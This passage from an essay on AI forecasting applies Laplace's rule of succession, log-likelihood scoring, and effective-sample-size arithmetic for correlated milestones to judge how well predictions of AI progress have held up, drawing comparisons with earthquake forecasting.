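Many milestones have no trend to continue. Nothing about a proof of a famous conjecture is half finished in a way that anyone can plot. For general AI, Tom Davidson proposed a null model in 2021 that starts from Laplace's rule of succession, an eighteenth-century formula for events that have not happened yet. If people have tried for n years without success, the chance of success within the next d years is

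d / (n + 1 + d)

The rule treats every possible yearly success rate as equally likely at the start. Each failed year then counts against the high rates.

If AI research began in 1956, there had been 64 years without success by 2020, and the rule gives a 20 per cent chance of success by 2036. Davidson thought this too high, because the rule implies a 50 per cent chance of success in the very first year. If the first-year chance is one in 300 instead, the 1 in the formula becomes 299 and the chance by 2036 falls to 4 per cent. Counting research effort instead of calendar years raises the chance, and his central estimate was about 8 per cent.

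Laplace's rule ignores everything known about how AI works, so a forecaster with real insight ought to beat it. If the September solution is correct, the mathematics forecasts did not beat it. The Millennium problems date from 2000, so by the end of 2024 they had gone about 25 years without an AI solution. The rule sets the median remaining wait at the wait so far plus one year, so it gave a 50 per cent chance of a solution by about 2050. The surveyed researchers' median was 2054. In mid-2025 the rule gave about a 9 per cent chance of a solution by the end of 2027, slightly more than Todd's 7 per cent.

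If it is, Todd's 7 per cent scores log 0.07, or −2.66, on the likelihood score from the seismic gap tests. Nishenko's 93 per cent for Parkfield scored the same, because no earthquake came. The rule's 9 per cent scores about −2.4. This is a single event, and the start year is debatable, because 2000 is when the prizes began, not when people began trying to solve the problems with AI.

### Scoring five milestones

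Most AI forecasters give a median date or a range for each milestone, but a likelihood score needs a probability that a defined event will happen by a fixed deadline, as in Nishenko's list. Suppose one forecaster gives each of five milestones a 0.4 probability of happening by the end of 2027, another gives each of the same milestones 0.8, and two of the five happen.

The first forecaster gave this outcome a probability of

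0.4² × 0.6³ = 0.0346

and the second gave it

0.8² × 0.2³ = 0.0051

The outcome was about 6.7 times as likely under the first forecast as under the second, more confident one. Their log scores are −3.4 and −5.3. The confident forecast scored better on the two milestones that happened, but worse by a larger margin on the three that did not.

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the milestones are independent, but AI milestones usually aren't, because they all depend on the same few companies and training methods. Suppose instead that both forecasters think there are two possible futures. In the fast one, each milestone has a 95 per cent chance of happening by the deadline, and in the slow one each has a 30 per cent chance. To get an average probability of 0.8, the second forecaster must give the fast future a 77 per cent chance. The first forecaster gives it 15 per cent.

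Two successes out of five almost never happen in the fast future, so the result mainly shows that the future was slow. The first forecaster had given the slow future a probability of 85 per cent, and the second 23 per cent. The ratio between their likelihoods falls from 6.7 to about 3.6 because the five milestones mostly provide evidence on one question, whether the future was fast or slow. A fair test therefore requires each forecaster to state how the milestones are correlated, or to publish simulated futures that a tester can score as a whole. The AI Futures Project's model already produces such simulations.

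### How many independent tests there have been

Kagan and colleagues wanted 15 to 20 events for a decisive test of an earthquake model. The AI record has about that many results, counting the seven forecasts in the table above, Cotra's horizon, the eight models in Malo's comparison and the mathematics result, but they aren't independent. The faster growth that began in 2024 explains most of the misses. Once it had put one model above the old trend line, the next seven were likely to be above it too.

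The effect of such links can be calculated. If n results all have the same correlation ρ with one another, their average is about as informative as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent results. With a correlation of 0.5, nine results are worth 1.8 independent ones and 100 results are worth just under two. However many benchmarks a forecaster adds, the total never exceeds 1/ρ. Reaching even 15 would need an average correlation below 0.07, which is unlikely among measures of the same few AI systems. Nishenko's zones were much better in this respect, because a great earthquake in Alaska says little about the chance of one in Chile.

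The selection of forecasts is another problem. Todd chose which ones to compare in October 2026, when he already knew the outcomes, and AI 2027 combined its results using a method chosen after they were known. Todd's panel forecasts were at least fixed in advance. Benchmarks are selected too, since people write more about those on which AI systems improve quickly, and a test on which systems stayed at zero would probably get little attention.

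Additional years of data will help more than additional benchmarks, because growth could speed up or slow down several times and each change would test the trend again. So far the record contains one clear change of pace, and the forecasters who gave the most weight to the latest data did best on it.
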